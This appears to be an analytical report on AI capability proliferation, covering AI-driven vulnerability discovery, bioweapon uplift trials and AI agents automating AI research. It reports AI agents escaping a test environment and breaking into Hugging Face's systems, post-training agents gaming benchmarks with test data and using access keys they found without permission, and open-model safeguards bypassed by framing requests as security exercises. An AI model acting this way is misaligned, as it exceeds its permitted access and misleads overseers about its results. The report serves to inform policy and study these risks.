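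This was only partly due to the model. Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computing, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Z.ai says its own models, which score lower, found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Mythos Preview's advantage may have been fewer false alarms, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by building an exploit for it. When there are thousands of reports, fewer false alarms save the people checking them a good deal of time.

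Just Security points out that organisations often take weeks or months to install available fixes, and that schools, hospitals and utilities run old systems that no longer receive them. Glasswing also left out most of the world. European governments complained that they had little access, and the Trump administration reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organisations. The delay helped large American companies first, and helped everyone else only to the extent that they used those companies' software and kept it up to date.

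Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit Firefox after a fix was published but before it reached users' computers (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. The researchers reported one unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it.

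The $1,000 figure is somewhat misleading, since the team had already spent over $100,000 preparing and testing its set-up. A criminal would have to pay for some of that too, though only once. A similar sum spent on attacking Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. The experiment suggests that a head start in finding flaws helps much less if the fixes are slow to reach users. Both browsers now get weekly updates, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough.

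The defenders' lead over people without permission to use such models ended with the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The model has 753 billion weights. At one byte each, the format in which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, they would fit on ten of the 80-gigabyte chips that the criminals RAND describes would have to rent. The safeguards would not be much of an obstacle either. Fasano and colleagues got round them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, all of which failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Ament and colleagues met no refusals when they described their work to the model as a security exercise. CAISI had similarly found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused to build an exploit.

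### Would an open release in April have been survivable?

On 6 October Nathan Lambert, who doubts that distillation matters much, argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public sign that much had changed. He also wrote that if Mythos Preview had accidentally become an open-weight model in April, "the world would have been more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would have accelerated what was already happening rather than introduced something new in kind.

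His evidence supports a weaker conclusion. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent almost five months looking for flaws with better models than attackers had. A calm September may mean that the danger was never great, or that the delay worked. The figure of 10,000 counts only the flaws that Glasswing found. To know what would have happened in April, one would also need to know how many of those flaws would otherwise have been open to attack, and how many of that group the owners had repaired by the end of August.

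A month was also too short to judge. Victims don't always notice a break-in quickly, and they can seldom tell which model the attacker used. Attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no records with its developer. This is one reason Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, was more worried about open models than about Anthropic's. He described a criminal economy of many specialists, in which private AI agents could help at almost every stage of an attack. A more powerful model doesn't help those criminals if only approved companies can use it.

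In late October, during what some people called "Black October", a rush of critical flaws became public, including some in GitLab, a service that companies use to store and manage code. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were overstretched, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. On 30 October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described these events as the moment when the risks of AI hacking began to materialise.

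It is unclear how much of the autumn's trouble GLM-5.3 caused. Disclosures would also rise if defenders were doing their job, and Lambert took the strain on responders as a sign of "the system working". He also pointed out that thieves were robbing cryptocurrency firms long before AI could help them. In the week GLM-5.3 was announced, the security company Dream reported that someone had already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

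When some of his critics objected that nobody serious had predicted a catastrophe, Lambert quoted statements from April. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said that if the model reached criminals or hostile states "it would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Lambert thought the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had been more reasonable in predicting "chaos", and said the chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital services.

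He largely stood by his essay, but was nervous about it and admitted that he is not a security expert. He conceded that he should have said what he meant by "fine", and that the word understates what is coming for anyone who had not expected turbulence. He now predicts an expensive change in how the whole industry maintains its software. That is much closer to what Anthropic said in April than his first essay was. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether attacks will spread from technology companies to public infrastructure.

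The wider dispute over open weights predates GLM-5.3. In July an industry letter defended them, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to it. Both sides could then cite GLM-5.3 as evidence. Three days after the announcement, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". But only weeks earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The company wanted to use AI to investigate, but safeguards on the leading American models treated the work as hacking and blocked it. It used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reported.

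That incident is a valid but narrow argument for open models. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would help a legitimate defender, and an American company could have provided one by verifying the user's identity. OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes that do this, and in June OpenAI made its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But a defender under attack may not have time to apply, and one outside the United States may not be eligible.

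Lawfare drew the most pessimistic conclusion in June, two months before GLM-5.3. It called the attempt to keep such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and said governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop machine. GLM-5.3 made that forecast more plausible, though it needs a rack of expensive chips and was still well behind Mythos 5. But Anthropic had never claimed that it could win the battle. It had hoped to have at least six months to repair software, and had a little under five.

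## Biological weapons: failed programmes and trials of AI help

GLM-5.3 could learn to build exploits by practice because a computer can check whether an exploit works. Practice in a biology laboratory is slower, since an experiment may take days or weeks and organisms don't always behave the same way. Scholars of past biological weapons programmes argue that this made practical skill the main obstacle, even for governments with plenty of money and documents. If AI supplies that skill, many more people could try to build such weapons, and developers would have a strong reason to withhold models that supply it.

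### Why governments struggled

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, makes the fullest version of this argument. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argued that a programme can gather the information and expertise it needs and still fail. Her 2014 book of the same name compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with that of a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo. It draws on more than ten years of research, including two years in Kazakhstan and interviews with former weapons scientists. Eden, Egert and colleagues debate the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), which includes her reply.

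Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers written instructions incomplete, because laboratories adapt procedures to their own conditions and rarely record the changes. One of her examples is a controversial virus experiment described in an eight-page article in the journal *Science* in 2012. The experiment took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and depended on a large team working in one place.

The United States ran its programme for almost three decades and built everything it needed for research, production and testing, but it never produced a weapon that suited its armed forces. Officials gave the programme low priority, reorganised it repeatedly and coordinated its parts badly. The Soviet Union spent far more and had a 20-year head start, but by the 1960s it had achieved about as much as the United States. Its facilities were far apart, secrecy kept their staff from learning from each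 other, and some scientists faked results to satisfy the planners. Both countries had long delays and repeated failures when they moved work from one site or team to another.

The Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty, bans these weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme for another two decades, but failed to produce weapons based on genetically engineered organisms. Iraq began with a reasonably strong group of scientists, then replaced many of them with people loyal to the ruling party. South Africa's programme director had complete freedom from political control and used it to enrich himself.

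Kathleen Vogel, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's closest collaborator, criticises analysts who count materials and equipment but ignore the people who must use them. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* supports this criticism with the history of a former production plant in Kazakhstan. It concludes that money, recipes and equipment were not enough, because the work also required skills that the staff had built up through experience. After the Soviet collapse, governments therefore had as much reason to worry about where the staff went as about the documents they left behind.

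The political scientist Jacques Hymans accepts most of this but warns that a programme that failed to produce a useful battlefield weapon may still have been extremely dangerous. A battlefield weapon must hit a target, work quickly and predictably, and spare the army that uses it, but someone who only wants to kill a lot of people can ignore these requirements. Hymans points to an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979, which might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town.

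Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the release was an accident with an unfinished product. She counts something as a weapon only if delivering it can cause mass casualties, and by that definition both superpowers succeeded. This makes her book less reassuring, because two of its five programmes overcame the barrier, though only with a superpower's resources. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, adds that the Soviet programme had so many problems that its failure with genetic engineering is weak evidence of what a better-run project could do.

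### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a private group trying to develop biological weapons. It began as a yoga school in the 1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, when it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. It had already attempted several biological attacks, none of which is known to have harmed anyone. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed the cult's chemical and biological programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), using interviews and correspondence with its former leaders.

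The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on these weapons, and it had some scientific training. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology. But the cult chose to work with bacteria, and Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that the programme head lacked the tacit knowledge for that. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said when he presented the study. With chemical weapons, he added, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe."

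The cult's chemical programme had the same leaders and operated under the same secrecy, but it succeeded. Its two main attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Bad organisation alone therefore can't explain why the biological programme failed. Besides skill, the programmes differed in access to supplies, since the cult could easily buy the equipment and materials for its chemical work.

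Secrecy made the lack of skill worse. The cult's leaders did most of the important work themselves, which made the programme easier to hide but cut it off from people who knew more. One of the study's main observations is that other groups will probably face the same choice between secrecy and expertise (reprinted in Wittes, 2011, *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*). The hierarchy also gave money and authority to people who were badly placed to judge the work and who exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. Fear of the police interrupted the programme several times. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the cult lost know-how when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

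Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, thinks the cult's failure had several causes, any of which might have been sufficient. If better advice had solved one problem, the cult would probably have run into the next. But he attributes its difficulties as much to bungling as to the nature of the task, so a more careful group might do better. Danzig and colleagues were struck that the cult kept trying after failures and accidents, and they warn that a failed attempt may be a sign that a successful one will follow.

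Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about how easily biological weapons could be made were a trick to waste his time. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, said his organisation had become interested in such weapons because "the enemy drew our attention to them". Publicity about what was possible encouraged others to try, as it had with GPT-2 and the atomic bomb.

### Kits, machines and hired services

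The skill needed for laboratory biology was falling before chatbots existed. Laboratories can buy kits for work that once took an experienced technician, order DNA from a company and send samples away for analysis. Synthetic biology emerged as a field around 2000, and its stated aim is to make biology easier to engineer. A policy article quoted in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes the field's programme as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge".

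Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, take a position between this and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's. They accept that information technology has partly eroded the barrier, but argue that ignoring what remains of it gives a distorted picture of the threat. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, by Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris, challenges the popular view that cheap DNA, amateur laboratories and student competitions are making dangerous biology available to anyone.

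Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a machine and its manual cannot replace people who know how to use them. She may be right about a whole project but underestimate how much easier its individual parts have become. A kit removes the need for skill in one procedure, but somebody still has to choose the right kit, notice when the result is wrong and fit the procedures together.

The US delegation to the Biological Weapons Convention also took up the argument in 2015, in a paper on tacit knowledge that cited both Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants the treaty's members to involve people who use a technology in assessing it, because a list of worrying inventions leaves out the skill each one requires.

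AI could help more than a kit, which does only one job, because a language model can suggest what went wrong with an experiment and answer follow-up questions. The British laser builders whom Collins studied got this kind of help by visiting and telephoning a laboratory with a working laser.

### Models against virologists

Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 to measure how well models give such practical help. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The full version has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model.

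Each such question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right about 6 per cent of the time and a ten-statement question about 0.1 per cent of the time. Virologists averaged 22.2 per cent, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question and permission to consult anything except language models and colleagues. The best model at the time outscored 94 per cent of them, even in their own specialities.

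This is an impressive result, but the comparison somewhat favours the models, because the test didn't let virologists re-examine a failed experiment, try something or ask a colleague, as they could in a lab. Still, many people who might misuse biology have no expert colleagues to ask, and for them the model's score is the more relevant one.

### Novices with AI on written tasks

A model's high score doesn't show that a novice could make use of its help. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested whether novices could, using 57 participants and eight sets of written and programming tasks. Some participants could use only the internet, with its AI features disabled. Others could also use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants had up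 to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI, about what tossing a coin would achieve on the shortest questions. With AI they scored 27.7 per cent, better than the virologists. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4 per cent without AI and 41.3 per cent with it, while experts scored 31.0 per cent. The experts stayed ahead only on a molecular biology test, where they scored 32.5 per cent and novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent.

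The virology result comes from ten people, none with a background in science or engineering. Each alternated between working with AI and without it, so differences in ability between people can't explain the gap. But ten people are too few to represent novices in general, and some of the study's participants already had experience testing language models.

AI gave no advantage on one task, which was to work out a difficult design in virology. All participants received the published paper that explained the underlying method. Those without AI scored 58.2 per cent and those with it scored 53.4 per cent, too small a difference to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues think the paper removed most of the need for AI, because the hard part would have been finding it. If they are right, some of the models' help on other tasks was explicit knowledge that a good librarian could also have found. The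 task had other flaws, including a missing section in the instructions, so this result is only weak evidence.

Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 per cent, almost twice the score of the novices with AI. The novices evidently rejected good advice or failed to ask for it, and better users would have got more out of the same models.

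Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. This goes beyond the evidence, because the Virology Capabilities Test excludes openly hazardous questions, so refusals were less likely than they would be for somebody trying to make a weapon. Many of the questions would be hard for a model to tell from ordinary science. As with programming, a model cannot refuse to help with the dangerous skill without also refusing to help with the useful one.

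### What developers found in their own trials

AI companies have run their own tests of uplift, meaning how much better people do with AI than with ordinary resources. According to Zhang and colleagues, novices in Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. These results contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. But earlier uplift studies were very small, with as few as 8 to 10 participants, and the company trials usually tested one model at a time, whereas a real user could check one model's answer against another's.

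Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it is much weaker evidence than showing that the models do help. Hardly any of the early tests involved laboratory work, and most asked people to find information or write a plan.

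### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of AI help with laboratory work, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks.

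Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory on five basic tasks, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus for research use. The organisers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked but could not ask another person for help. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

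The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had received four hours of training in how to use such models. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks:

| | Internet only (per cent) | With AI (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8 | 40.4 |
| Predicted by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0 | 27.0 |
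| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Five people succeeded without AI and four with it. Almost everyone found the work harder than expected, and the experts had been badly wrong about the value of AI. But with so few successes, the main result is consistent both with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

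The results for individual tasks are more informative. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, 79.7 per cent to 62.5, and was statistically significant. AI users also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them. They estimated from all the tasks combined that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

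The researchers chose this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. Even so, the range makes it unlikely that the benefit was fourfold, like the one found on written tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop these models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. But the researchers had registered their main measure beforehand, and the funders had no authority over the design.

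One result counts against a strong barrier of tacit knowledge. Researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult, because students usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded within eight weeks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Film can show how a skilled person moves and what healthy cells look like. Polanyi similarly thought that film of a swimmer could reveal some of what keeps her afloat. Some of the knowledge that once required a teacher in person had apparently become available online without AI.

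### Why the tests and the trial disagree

Someone who can judge a procedure correctly in a written test may still fail to carry it out in a laboratory. Suppose a project has ten stages, five that depend on knowing what to do and five that depend on doing it well, and that a novice has a 70 per cent chance of getting through each (invented numbers). The chance of completing the project is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. Perfect advice from an AI system would make the five knowledge stages certain and raise the chance to 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. Success would be about six times as likely, but five out of six novices would still fail.

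The models in the trial gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. AI users placed their first orders for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones.

Novices also have trouble knowing what to ask. In a written test, an expert has already described the problem in technical language and included the relevant details. A beginner looking at a failed experiment may not know which details matter, and can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Four in ten AI users never showed a model a picture of their work. Collins's laser builders had the same difficulty, but a visitor from a working laboratory could notice a problem that nobody had thought to mention.

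People who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly better at growing cells than those who exchanged less. Participants with access to AI lost confidence in it over the weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys of users' impressions, but it may also mean that four hours of training was too little.

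The other problem is that participants mostly used older models, because OpenAI released GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had replaced those older models. Hong and colleagues say their findings should not be used to estimate the worst a frontier model could do. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, still relies on written tests for this question. It used only the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which it says measure relevant knowledge rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

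### How much of the barrier is left

The case that AI is lowering the barrier is strongest for people who are neither experts nor complete beginners. Aum's chief biologist had scientific training, but in the wrong speciality. Someone with that background can describe a problem and spot a foolish answer, which the novices in the trial often could not do. Hong and colleagues suggest that this ability may explain why, in other studies, AI has sped up the work of trained researchers. A trial of novices provides little evidence about such people, who far outnumber weapons specialists.

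AI could also ease the trade-off between secrecy and skill that hampered the cult. A group that needed a bacteriologist once had to recruit one, who might refuse or go to the police. Now the group can get advice from a model without telling another person about the plot, and if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no company can monitor the conversation. Zhang and colleagues argue that AI is already making specialised expertise less important. As laboratories automate more of their work, some of the manual skill that models can't supply may also become unnecessary.

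However, the trial was much easier than a real programme would be. Participants had a working laboratory and the right materials somewhere in the store room, and they did not have to hide or combine the tasks into one project. Fewer than one in fifteen completed the central tasks, with or without AI. Programmes that got much further, with years of work and trained staff, still had trouble with production, delivery and management. No published trial has tested whether AI helps with those problems. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases suggest that more knowledge would not have rescued a programme whose director was stealing from it or whose scientists were afraid to report bad news.

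The evidence from 2025 is consistent with AI partly eroding the barriers to making biological weapons. AI gave novices much better answers and probably somewhat better results in the lab, but it didn't make them competent biologists in eight weeks. That evidence is now over a year old, and better models could well avoid the errors that held the AI users back, such as recommending the wrong DNA sequences. The problems of manual skill and organisation will probably last longer.

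Withholding models can no longer prevent the modest benefit that Hong and colleagues measured. Their participants used mid-2025 models without filters, and the best open-weight models of December 2026 are far more capable in general and have safeguards that users can remove. A developer can now withhold only the additional help that its newest model would give, which no public laboratory trial has yet measured.

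## AI systems that do AI research

AI research gives much quicker feedback than laboratory biology. A small training run can show within minutes whether a change has helped, and an AI agent can make the change, start the run and read the result by itself. If AI can supply practical skill in any field, AI research is likely to be one of the first. That would weaken containment, because a rival who could get research skill from a model would need less time to rebuild whatever a leading developer was withholding.

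### Reproducing published work

The developers who caught up with GPT-2 and GPT-3 started from papers, so it is useful to test whether an agent can turn a paper into working code. In *PaperBench* (2025), OpenAI's researchers had agents replicate 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch, using marking schemes they had checked with each paper's writers. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21 per cent of the marks. On three of the papers, researchers who had or were working towards machine-learning PhDs scored 41 per cent after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 27 per cent.

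*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) set a narrower task. It gave agents a program for training a small model and asked them to reproduce the next improvement that people had made to it, with 19 improvements in all. The agents struggled even with detailed hints, some of which read like a research paper. In mid-2025, AI agents evidently had some of the same trouble working from written descriptions as Collins's laser builders.

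Agents have improved a great deal since then. In a test called CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a paper and reruns everything to confirm the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that agents succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum fifteen months later. CORE-Bench is easier than PaperBench because the agent doesn't have to write the code. Tests in which an agent has to improve something by experiment are better evidence of the skill that papers leave out.

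### Speeding up a small training run

Since May 2024, programmers have competed in the "nanoGPT speedrun" to train a model with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. In April, METR (2026) analysed the first 77 records, in which 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half over nearly two years, a 31-fold improvement.

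AI agents shared credit with a person for four records. None of the four involved a deep idea, though one agent discovered that one of the program's settings had no effect, which people had missed for months. METR rightly doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, since four records are few and recent human records looked similar. Simple and moderately difficult changes, such as adopting a newly released software library, accounted for a factor of about 21 in the total improvement, so an agent that could make only such changes would still be a useful research assistant.

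Companies have since given agents much more time and computing power. In May, the AI company Prime Intellect described in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, from the research company Intology, agents recovered only 9.3 per cent of human progress, because they mostly tuned settings and rarely tried a new algorithm.

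The largest public experiment is Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models. The agents had no access to the internet. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. Prime Intellect scored each model by how much of that gap it closed:

share of gap closed = (3,290 − steps needed) / (3,290 − 2,600).

| Model | Weights | Fewest steps | Gap closed (per cent) |
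|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 2,726 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 2,920 | 53.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 2,930 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 3,042 | 35.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 3,150 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3,234 | 8.1 |

These are each model's best results, and they depend partly on luck and on how long Prime Intellect let a promising run continue. Fable 5's best run took almost nine days and Opus 5's about three. But those two models also led when Prime Intellect compared all the models after the same amount of time or the same number of experiments.

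No model invented a fundamentally new method. Almost all of them found the same good ideas, but they differed in how they handled experiments. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one unlucky run, or blamed the idea for a crash that their own code had caused. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas after changing other parts of the program. Prime Intellect's instructions slightly overstated how much results vary by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured this variation for itself, and in 42 it also discovered a second, smaller source of variation that the instructions had deliberately left out. The bomb designers MacKenzie and Spinardi studied called a similar skill "judgement".

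Anthropic tests how much a model can speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original program is, so these results are no reason to expect a similar gain in a real training run.

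### Improving a model after its first training

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, tested a larger part of the work. Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after it has learned to predict text, including the stage that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1. Each agent received a small base model, a target test, one chip for ten hours and access to the internet. It had to find its own data and write its own programs. The researchers used four base models and seven tests, and published these averages in March:

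| | Average score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 |
| Base models shown a few examples of the expected answers | 18.1 |
| Base models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Versions trained by the models' own developers | 51.1 |

The second row suggests that much of what the agents achieved was teaching the models the right format. The agents did better on narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma model to score 89 per cent at calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67 per cent. However, Google wanted a model that was good at many tasks, and the agent had to improve only this one.

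In one logged run, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 began training a model to program, using about 203,000 examples, but the training hit a time limit when it was 38 per cent complete. With about four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and tried again. It then fixed a missing file and trained once more on 30,000. The model's score rose from zero to 37.3 per cent, and the agent's use of Opus cost $4.62.

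By November the scores were much higher. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which presents a system for automating this work, gives results for one of the four base models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The base model scored 4.5 per cent and Alibaba's own trained version scored 44.8. GPT-5.6 Sol trained the base model to 36.5, Claude Opus 4.8 to 30.8 and the open-weight Kimi K3 to 30.3. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79 per cent of the gap between the base model and Alibaba's version, while the best agent in March had closed 36 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the March figure covers all four base models. GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored higher than Alibaba's on function calls (93.5 against 84.0) but far lower on creative writing (13.6 against 49.2). A program can check a function call more easily than it can judge the quality of a story.

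Some agents in PostTrainBench cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a finished model they had downloaded, or using, without permission, access keys they had found. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to check for the first two kinds of cheating. A novice who relied on such an agent might believe its false results, which limits how far the agent can make up for the novice's lack of skill.

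### What developers report

According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google said in April that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, and that engineers approved the AI-generated code. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company adopted in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

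These figures are a poor measure of how fast research is going. Anthropic's engineers now add eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the typical respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In July, METR (2026) called similar staff surveys useful but difficult to interpret as measures of acceleration. In one such survey, 4 of 18 respondents thought that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

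Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026). But none of that work was fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work*, 2026).

METR's October assessment of Anthropic is the best outside estimate. According to a summary by Globaia, METR thinks the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes about 80 per cent of the speedup to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. It also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

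An old rule in computing, Amdahl's law, helps explain why large gains on individual tasks produce a smaller gain overall. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

To use invented figures, if AI did 80 per cent of a project's work ten times as fast, the whole project would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would only raise that to 5, because the other 20 per cent of the work would take as long as before. Anthropic has already found that its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

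Researchers disagree about how much AI progress accelerates when staff work faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that it would take only about a fivefold acceleration of labour. METR's later estimate fits Redwood's view better, although Anthropic's models had also improved in the meantime.

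Nobody outside the AI companies can say when AI will do AI research alone. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark forecast in May a better than 60 per cent chance that a model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells such models.

### Know-how in a file

If a model has good experimental habits, anyone who can run it can use them without knowing anyone at the company that made it. The weights would then contain part of the skill needed to build the next model, and a leak or an open release would spread that skill too.

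Prime Intellect's experiment is good evidence for part of this argument because its agents could not look anything up. They had only a starting program, a rulebook and what they learned from their own runs, so the rest of what they knew about training must have come from their weights. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, closed half the gap to the best human entry, so anyone can download a useful amount of training know-how.

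METR warns that a model in a speedrun may be using tricks that were in its training data, which is a serious problem for measuring originality. But those tricks are as useful as new ones to someone trying to catch up with a leading developer.

There is much less evidence that a model's weights contain its developer's secrets. The methods that worked in Prime Intellect's runs all resembled published ones. But a developer could deliberately put more of its know-how into a model. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate large numbers of post-training tasks and collect records of agents working on them, so that a base model can learn the skill itself. Most earlier systems improved only the software around the model. If a company trained a model on records of its own engineers at work, the weights might well contain private know-how,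 and anyone who stole the weights would get it too. This is conjecture, since no developer has publicly said that this has happened.

AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that automated research makes internal models far more valuable to thieves, because a stolen model can do research continuously. Results since then support the weaker claim that a leading model stolen today, unlike GPT-3, could ably help build its successor, but the thief would still have to decide what to build.

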